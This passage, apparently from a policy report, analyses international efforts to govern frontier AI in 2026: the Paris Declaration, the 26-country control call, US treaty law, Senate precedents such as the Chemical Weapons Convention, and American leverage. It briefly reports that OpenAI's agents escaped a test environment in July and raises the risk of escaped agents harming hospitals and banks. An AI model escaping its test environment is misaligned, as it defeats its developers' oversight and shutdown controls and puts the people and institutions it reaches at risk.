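Support grew quickly. Perspektif's *26 Ülkeden Yapay Zekâ İçin Küresel Denetim Çağrısı* (2026) reported that 26 countries had signed by 25 September, including France, which had joined two days earlier. The United States, China, Britain, Italy and Poland had not signed. Britain's prime minister, Andy Burnham, wanted to broker a separate global AI agreement during the country's coming G20 presidency, according to Stanciuc's *Dutch government publishes frontier AI control call* (2026).

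Seven weeks later Macron gathered a smaller group that included developers. Nine governments and nine companies signed a declaration in Paris on 9 November, according to the Dutch government's *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026). The governments were Bahrain, Britain, Canada, Finland, France, Japan, the Netherlands, Norway and Sierra Leone. The companies included OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. Stanciuc's *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (2026) reported that Bessent took part in the discussions but the United States didn't sign, and neither did China, Google or Meta.

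| Initiative | Members or signatories | United States | China | Legal form |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UN panel and Dialogue | All UN members may take part | Voted against appointing the panel | In | General Assembly resolution |
| WAICO | 38 founding members by November 2026 | Out | In, as founder and host | Treaty |
| Call for Control of Frontier AI Models | 26 countries and the Commission's president by 25 September | Out | Out | Political commitment |
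| Paris Declaration | Nine countries and nine companies | Took part, didn't sign | Out | Political commitment and company pledge |

In Paris, developers promised to build ways to shut down models under their control, "including during training and internal use". That wording covers the kind of test that OpenAI's agents escaped from in July, whereas most rules for products on the market do not. The signatories also agreed to work on a shared evaluation framework and rapid alerts about serious incidents. But developers will support outside evaluation only "where appropriate", and the text sets no common risk limit. The French safety group CeSIA complained that it lacked enforcement power. It improves on the September statement because two leading American developers made promises that their government would not make, but these promises are as easy to break as those made in Seoul.

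### What the signatories could do alone

The 26 governments that backed the September statement have more power over market access than over training. If a testing rule cost a developer $100 million a year, the developer would leave a country where it earned only $20 million rather than comply. Ten such countries with one shared rule could make it comply, because leaving them all would cost it $200 million. The EU already has a large market and rules for general-purpose models, so Canada, Australia or Singapore could ask for the same evidence that developers give the EU, at little extra cost to the developer.

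A rule on products would miss a model that the developer uses only internally. The coalition could address this by regulating the seller as well, for example by refusing to license any model from a company that had no independent oversight of its internal tests. Such a rule would have given OpenAI a commercial reason to open its test environment to inspection before July. It would not affect a developer that sells nothing in those countries, and it would do little about open weights, which people can download from anywhere.

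Such a coalition could work like the minimum corporate tax of 15% that more than 130 countries agreed on in 2021. If a haven taxed a company less, other countries could collect the difference, so the plan didn't need every haven to join. But in 2025, after the US Congress considered retaliatory taxes, the other G7 countries agreed to exempt American multinationals. A coalition that barred American models should expect similar pressure.

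Shared testing is easier because it threatens nobody's sales. Six of the ten members of the safety institutes' network backed the September statement: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Kenya and Singapore. They could divide the work of designing tests and examining open-weight models. The Paris Declaration's signatories also agreed to publish non-sensitive results in a standard format and create a public repository for them. Some of this cooperation has begun between pairs of countries. In November Britain and Norway agreed to explore sharing their institutes' testing practices, although the Cabinet Office's *United Kingdom-Norway Joint Statement of intent on Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the agreement creates no legal obligations. Norway also plans to make frontier AI safety its priority when it chairs Nordic-Baltic digital cooperation in 2027, according to Nordic Defence Sector's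 *Norway to put frontier AI safety first as Nordic digital chair* (2026).

These governments would learn more about the risks by sharing testing, but they would still need developers' consent to test closed models. They could instead require developers to submit a model for testing as a condition of selling it in their markets.

Chips are potentially the signatories' strongest source of leverage. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the machines that print the most advanced chips, and German companies supply the machines' mirrors and lasers. The Dutch and German governments both signed the September statement. They could in theory block the supply of machines used to make chips for developers outside an agreement.

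In practice, this leverage would be very hard to use against the United States. ASML's machines contain American parts, so Washington can also restrict their export, and most of the chips come from Taiwan. A cut-off would slow the supply of future chips but leave existing data centres running. The Netherlands has kept its most advanced machines from China since 2019, largely at American urging, so this leverage already serves American policy. Norway has also moved closer to that policy by joining Pax Silica, an American-led group on secure supply chains for AI and chips (Norwegian government, *Norway Joins the Pax Silica Initiative*). A country that relies on the United States for its security is unlikely to threaten American chip supplies over AI testing.

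Middle-sized countries could also build frontier models themselves. *A Blueprint for Multinational Advanced AI Development* proposes that they pool specialised data, share computing infrastructure and concentrate on reliable AI, which companies in high-value industries need. Having their own developer would strengthen their bargaining position and make them less dependent on American products. But the six smaller G7 countries had about one-fourteenth as much compute as the United States in 2025, so they would have to use their chips far more efficiently to catch up. Being behind would also give their developer a reason to skip tests.

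### What countries without frontier developers want

Most countries will never host a frontier developer, but an escaped agent or a cheap hacking model could still harm their hospitals and banks. Many also worry that they will get too little AI. In the September statement, signatories raised both concerns when they asked for stronger oversight "without widening the gap" in access between countries.

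Guey and colleagues' scores show why such countries might look beyond the Western groups. They rated each body's emphasis on closing the gap between rich and poor countries from 0 to 2. The UN bodies, the African Union's strategy and WAICO all got 2. Of the eight Western-led or like-minded bodies and agreements, six got 0 and none got more than 1. The ratings measure emphasis, but a country that wants trained staff and computing time will care more about what each body delivers. China has promised 5,000 AI training places for developing countries over five years. That is about seven places a year for each of the 134 members of the G77, the main group of developing countries at the UN, if the places are spread evenly.

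Governments don't have to choose one side. Kazakhstan and South Africa each signed both the WAICO agreement and the September statement. Digital Policy Alert's *Agreement on Establishment of the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization* names South Africa among WAICO's founders. Signing both is reasonable for a country that wants training and technology from one group and testing expertise from the other. Because countries can sign both, a long list of signatories is weak evidence that they would vote together or enforce a common rule.

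These countries can ask for something in return for joining an agreement. China and India stayed out of the Montreal Protocol until its members agreed in 1990 to create a fund to help poorer countries pay for substitutes. Both joined soon afterwards, and every UN member eventually followed. The members also tightened the rules at the meeting that created the fund, so wide membership didn't require weak limits.

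AI is harder to share safely than refrigerants. If governments offered unrestricted model weights to attract members, they could spread the abilities the agreement was meant to contain. Supervised access to computing power and models would be safer, but the provider could still cut a country off, as the US government showed in June when it took two American models offline worldwide. Training local testers and issuing warnings promptly would carry much less risk. The Elders, a group of former leaders, want AI safety to include social, political and economic effects, with an essential role for the UN. That broader agenda would attract more countries than a narrow one on catastrophic risk, but it would also give them more to disagree about. A separate agreement on frontier testing that includes help for poorer members could be put to a vote in Nairobi or Jakarta without waiting for agreement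 on the rest of the agenda.

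## What the United States can do, and what happens without it

Only the United States can regulate what American developers do at home, although other countries can regulate what those developers sell to them. The US government could therefore do more than any other to make an agreement on frontier AI effective, or to prevent one. How much an American president can promise, and for how long, depends on American law as well as the president's views.

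### Four ways to make an agreement

A president can make a treaty in the American sense only if two thirds of the senators present consent, as the Congressional Research Service's *Senate Consideration of Treaties* (2026) explains. If all 100 senators vote, that takes 67 votes, so 34 senators can block a treaty. Neither party has held 67 seats since the 1960s. The Senate can also attach conditions that the president must accept to ratify the treaty.

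Congress can instead approve an agreement by passing an ordinary law. This takes a majority in each house, although opponents in the Senate can usually hold up a bill until 60 members vote to end debate. The choice of route can decide the result. In 1993 the Senate approved the North American Free Trade Agreement (NAFTA) this way by 61 votes to 38. In 2012 a UN convention on the rights of disabled people got the same vote but failed because the president had submitted it as a treaty.

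A president can also make a binding agreement alone, on subjects where the Constitution gives the president enough authority. Mulligan (2023), in *International Law and Agreements*, gives the example of the 1973 agreement that ended American participation in the Vietnam War. Mulligan cites estimates that executive agreements of all kinds make up over 90% of the country's binding agreements. An agreement made by the president alone generally can't override a law that Congress has passed within its own powers, and it is unlikely to give the president new authority over private developers.

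Presidents claim they can make political commitments, such as the SI Dialogue, without anyone's approval. Under a law that took effect in September 2023, the executive branch must report significant political commitments to Congress and publish them. The law exempts those made under military or intelligence authority, so a promise about military AI could lawfully stay secret.

| Route | Who must approve | How a president can leave | What it could contain |
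|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty | President and two thirds of the senators present | By giving notice, in modern practice without a vote | A cap on training, with inspections |
| Agreement approved by Congress | President and both houses | By giving notice, unless the law restricts this | The same cap, or access to chips |
| Agreement by the president alone | President | By giving whatever notice it requires | A duty to warn of incidents |
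| Political commitment | President | At any time | Talks and shared testing methods |

Lawyers disagree about whether both houses of Congress can approve anything that would otherwise need a treaty, and no court has settled the question. A 1961 law requires either a treaty or an act of Congress before the United States limits its armaments "in a militarily significant manner". Congress passed an act to approve the 1972 agreement that froze American and Soviet missile launchers. It is unclear whether a cap on civilian AI models would count as a limit on armaments, but a cap that included military models probably would. A president could therefore agree to warn Beijing about escaped agents without Congress, but probably couldn't accept MIRI's draft that way.

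### How a president can undo an agreement

Joining a treaty takes 67 Senate votes, but in practice a president can withdraw from one without Congress. In the nineteenth century, presidents and Congress usually shared the power to end treaties. Presidents began to act alone in the twentieth, and when Jimmy Carter ended a defence treaty with Taiwan, members of Congress sued. The Supreme Court dismissed the case in 1979 without deciding who was right. In 2020 the Justice Department claimed that only the president could withdraw from a treaty and that Congress could not even require 120 days' notice.

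If Congress approves an agreement by law, it can set the terms for leaving. When the United States joined the World Health Organization in 1948, Congress required a year's notice for withdrawal. Donald Trump gave notice in January 2025, and the country left a year later. Agreements that depend on the president alone are the least stable. The United States joined the Paris climate agreement in 2016, left in 2020, rejoined in 2021 and left again in 2026.

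So the Senate's consent adds less permanence than one might expect, given how hard it is to get. A domestic law that implements an agreement may last longer. In 1998 Congress made it a crime for Americans to make or use chemical weapons, and withdrawing from the Chemical Weapons Convention would not repeal that law. By contrast, Joe Biden used an executive order in 2023 to make developers report training runs above 10^26 FLOP, and Donald Trump revoked it on his first day back in office. A foreign government that wants American restraint to outlast the next election should ask for a domestic law as well as a signed agreement.

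That law would not be permanent either. Congress can later pass a law that contradicts a treaty, and American courts will apply the newer law, even though other countries can still complain that the United States has breached the treaty.

### Two votes in the Senate

The Senate approved the Chemical Weapons Convention on 24 April 1997 by 74 votes to 26, seven more than required. All 45 Democrats and 29 of the 55 Republicans voted for it (ProPublica, *Senate Vote 51*). It helped that Republicans had done most of the earlier work. Ronald Reagan's administration had begun the treaty and George H. W. Bush's had signed it, as Bill Clinton noted in his *Statement on the Senate Decision* (1997).

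The chemical industry also wanted the treaty. In a letter quoted in the Congressional Record, the heads of 53 large chemical companies warned that staying out could cost them hundreds of millions of dollars in foreign sales. According to The Independent, Clinton won over the Republican leader, Trent Lott, by promising to withdraw from the treaty if it caused chemical weapons to spread.

The Senate attached a long list of conditions to its approval. One forbids inspectors to send samples collected in the United States to a foreign laboratory, and the 1998 law lets the president refuse an inspection that might threaten national security. Senators would probably want something similar in an AI treaty, such as a ban on foreign inspectors handling American model weights. China could then demand the same, and neither country would be able to check what the other's models can do.

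Two and a half years later, on 13 October 1999, the Senate rejected the nuclear test ban treaty by 51 votes to 48. Only four Republicans supported it, and one Democrat, Robert Byrd, voted "present", according to USIS Washington File's *Congressional Report, Wednesday, October 13* (1999). Senators from both parties had tried to postpone the vote, probably until 2001, but their talks collapsed that day. Opponents argued that other countries could hide small tests and that the United States might need to test its own weapons to keep them reliable. The test ban was the first security treaty the Senate had defeated since the Treaty of Versailles, according to the Arms Control Association's *Senate Rejects Comprehensive Test Ban Treaty; Clinton Vows to Continue Moratorium*.

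The United States had already decided to destroy most of its chemical weapons before it joined the treaty banning them, but many senators wanted to keep the option of nuclear tests. A limit on frontier training would resemble the test ban in this respect, since it would restrict work that the country is still doing and leads in.

The treaties' rules on entry into force mattered too. The Chemical Weapons Convention needed ratification by any 65 countries to take effect. By April 1997 enough had ratified it that it would start on 29 April with or without the United States. Rejecting it would have left American companies facing trade restrictions, and the United States with no inspectors and no seat on the governing council. The test ban could not take effect without the United States, so the Senate could block it, and American companies lost no sales when it did.

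Drafters of an AI treaty could copy the Chemical Weapons Convention and allow the treaty to take effect without the United States. That would put pressure on the Senate to ratify only if countries outside the treaty lost something valuable. Losing access to the European market might be enough, but a treaty that began without the United States would leave out about three quarters of the world's AI computing power, and China would have little reason to accept limits under it.

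### What the administration wants

In July 2025 the White House published its AI Action Plan, which describes a race for "global dominance" in AI. The plan calls for American diplomats to use their position in international bodies to promote innovation and counter Chinese influence. It also calls for American companies to sell complete AI systems, from chips to applications, to allies. It assigns CAISI, the government's testing institute, to evaluate frontier models for national security risks.

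That September, Trump told the UN General Assembly that his administration would lead an international effort to enforce the Biological Weapons Convention, using AI to verify compliance. But the next day, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told the Security Council that the United States rejected efforts by international bodies to assert "centralized control and global governance of AI". The administration evidently objects more to foreign authority over American AI than to international enforcement itself.

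In January 2026 Trump also ordered the United States to withdraw from 66 international organisations, 31 of them in the UN system. The list included the 1992 climate convention, which the Senate had approved. Chatham House argues that American withdrawals have undermined the existing institutions of international governance. The effect on AI is more limited, because the list left out the OECD and the International Telecommunication Union. A president can't order the country out of ISO, because its American member, ANSI, is a private organisation.

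Trump's remarks on AI regulation have been fairly consistent. Before Xi's visit to the White House in September 2026, he said he wanted to leave AI where it was, and The Business Times reported that he favoured unfettered development to keep the country's edge. At the APEC summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said it had "some bad elements" that needed careful management. He then opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026). CBS News' *Trump and Xi speak at APEC summit* reported that he promised to block "globalist regulation" because he did not want to destroy AI's "tremendous potential". He accepted "minimum guardrails" the same day, which suggests he will tolerate some rules if he negotiates them himself.

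Competition is probably the administration's best reason for refusing limits, because if the United States held back alone, it would lose its lead and be exposed to Chinese models. The administration also has reason to doubt that international bodies would write good rules. The UN talks on autonomous weapons have produced none, and American voters can't remove international officials who make mistakes. Limits could also delay useful AI, and people would go without its benefits in the meantime.

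These are good arguments against a slow or one-sided agreement, but weaker ones against an agreement that bound China equally and let Americans check its compliance, because the United States would then give up progress but keep its position relative to China. The administration could still reply that nobody knows how to verify strict limits, and it would be right about a cap of 10^24 FLOP.

### More control at home

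The administration took more control of American developers while it resisted outside rules. Its June 2026 order on pre-release access to models rules out any licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to take Anthropic's two most advanced models offline. OpenAI then limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) concludes that this amounts to licensing in practice.

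Export law lets the Commerce Department require a licence before controlled technology goes abroad or reaches a foreigner inside the United States. A model on the internet has users in many countries, and a company can't easily tell which of its customers in the United States are citizens. An export rule can therefore force a company to shut a model down for everyone. Export law is much less suited to stopping a company from training a model it doesn't release.

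A government can control AI developers at home and consistently reject control from abroad, because it can think that AI needs supervision and still want to be the only supervisor. But secrecy makes its supervision less useful to other governments, which can hardly rely on American safeguards they know nothing about. In early November the administration was refusing to release information about how its access framework worked, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* (2026).

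Some members of Congress want to go much further. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. It would outlaw superintelligence and systems with certain "precursor" traits, pause advanced AI development and create a Department of Artificial Intelligence. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' "Superintelligence" Ban Would Criminalize Today's AI...* (2026) argues that the bill would also cover existing models. In November Casar named a narrower ban, on AI that builds better AI, as a priority for the next Congress.

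The bill could pass with fewer senators than a treaty needs, but it also needs the House and either the president's signature or a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto. After what Trump said in Shenzhen, a signature seems very unlikely. A ban that applied only to Americans would also put the country in the position the administration fears most. Congress could address that by having the ban take effect only after China had adopted an equivalent one and the president had certified that inspectors could check it.

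### Do domestic powers have to come first?

The chemical weapons case suggests that a country can join a treaty before it has the powers to comply, but can't fully keep its commitments until it has them. The United States ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in April 1997, but Congress didn't pass the law that let inspectors into private plants until October 1998, and international inspectors first visited American commercial plants in 2000. For three years, the United States was therefore behind on obligations that it expected others to meet. Chemical weapons technology changed little in that time, but several generations of AI models could be released during a three-year delay in complying with an AI treaty.

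The powers the US government needs depend on what it promises. It can exchange testing practices with China using what CAISI already knows. To make good use of the incident channel, it needs developers to report escaped agents within hours. California already requires large developers to report serious safety incidents, but it normally allows 15 days, and an attack abroad could be over by then. A cap on training would require the most power, because officials would have to know about a large run before it started and be able to forbid it. That is close to the licensing system in Belfield's plan.

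Domestic powers can also weaken the motive for an agreement, as Leicht and Chatham House argue, though only when American models cause the harm. For example, an American rule on test environments might have prevented the July break-in. Domestic powers are probably a precondition for a binding limit on training, and they make the other kinds of agreement more useful, but they don't give a reason to make any of these agreements.

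### What leverage Washington has

In treaty negotiations, the United States can offer or withhold chips, and it can open or close the data centres where most frontier training happens. If it supported a treaty, it could promise chips to members and deny them to everyone else, though this would put less pressure on China than on most countries. American companies also have far more money than the agencies that might regulate them. Chatham House cites an industry estimate that the largest cloud companies would make $527 billion in capital investments in 2026, and reports that the EU had set aside €1 billion to implement and enforce its AI Act.

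The United States can also use the same leverage against rules. In August 2025 Trump threatened tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered unfair to American technology companies. A small country that required tests of American models would have to take such a threat seriously.

The United States has less formal power over standards, because its delegation has only one vote in the ISO and IEC committee. Its influence comes mainly from writing good drafts. NIST has published guidance on misuse that an international committee could adapt, and American developers know more than anyone else about how frontier models fail. That influence would last for some time under an uninterested president, because the companies would keep sending people to the committee.

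The main American asset in summits and safety institutes is access to unreleased models. CAISI could invite other institutes to join its tests of these models, as it did with Britain in 2024. The Commerce Department could probably also use export controls to stop developers from showing them to foreign testers. Britain's institute tests American models with the developers' consent, so this testing depends partly on Washington not objecting.

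### With Washington absent, obstructive or leading

The League of Nations is the best-known case of an international institution that the United States did not join. Woodrow Wilson had done more than anyone to create it, but the Senate rejected the Treaty of Versailles in 1919 and again in 1920. This hobbled the League, as Dannheisser (1999) notes in *Senate Rejection of Test Ban Treaty Leaves Much Unresolved*. When Italy invaded Ethiopia in 1935, the League imposed sanctions but left out oil, partly because the United States produced more than half of the world's oil and its companies could have replaced whatever League members withheld. An AI treaty that denied computing power to violators would have the same gap if American cloud companies were free to sell to them.

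The test ban shows what happens when an agreement can't start without American consent. The Acronym Institute counted 155 signatories after the Senate's vote, but a few hold-outs, including the United States, kept the treaty from entering into force. Even so, its members built a worldwide network of sensors, and in the 25 years after the vote only North Korea is known to have set off a nuclear test explosion. Clinton promised to keep the American moratorium on testing, and his successors kept it for decades without a binding treaty. Countries could likewise build tools to monitor AI chips before a treaty takes effect. But nuclear powers that had already run many tests could stop without losing much, whereas AI developers expect to gain a great deal from the next training run.

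The Chemical Weapons Convention is the best precedent for American leadership. George H. W. Bush, then vice-president, presented a complete American draft in Geneva in 1984. The US ambassador to the talks later claimed "a leadership role" for his country, in a statement reprinted in Disarmament Diplomacy's *US Ratifies CWC* (1997). The talks were still slow, and for years the United States wanted to keep a small reserve of chemical weapons until every country capable of making them had joined. In May 1991 Bush, by then president, gave up that demand and the right to retaliate with chemical weapons. Negotiators finished the text sixteen months later.

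| Route | United States absent | United States obstructive | United States leading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treaty limiting training | Covers at most a quarter of AI computing power, and probably much less | May never take effect | Could cover most large runs, if China and Congress agree |
| US-China agreement | Impossible | Talks without results | Warnings soon, limits much later if at all |
| Technical standards | Continue, and EU law still reaches American products | Trade threats could delay or weaken the laws that give them force | Could reach frontier risks sooner |
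| Summits and safety institutes | Can test open models, and closed ones if developers consent | Could lose access to unreleased American models | Joint tests before release, on agreed terms |
| Coalitions and the UN | Can share evidence and warnings, and set rules for sales | Members that depend on Washington may drop out | Wider membership, but more suspicion of American control |

In late 2026 the United States takes part in some international efforts to govern AI but not others. It voted against appointing the UN's scientific panel, and it hasn't joined the 26 countries that called for control of frontier models. It still belongs to the network of safety institutes, and it started the SI Dialogue with China. It refused to sign the Paris summit's statement in 2025 but signed a less demanding one in New Delhi a year later.

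Standards and testing depend least on American support, because companies want to sell in Europe and some will let foreign institutes test their models anyway. That makes them the safer choice for other governments while Washington's position is uncertain. But they would restrain a developer's products far more than its internal training, and no coalition can replace the United States in restraining that training.

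Of the possible routes, a treaty gains the most from American leadership, but in 1991 that leadership worked through a concession. The nearest equivalent for AI would be for the United States to offer to open its data centres to inspection if China did the same. Because the United States has more computing power than China, it would be opening more to inspection, which is a good reason for Beijing to accept and for many senators to object.
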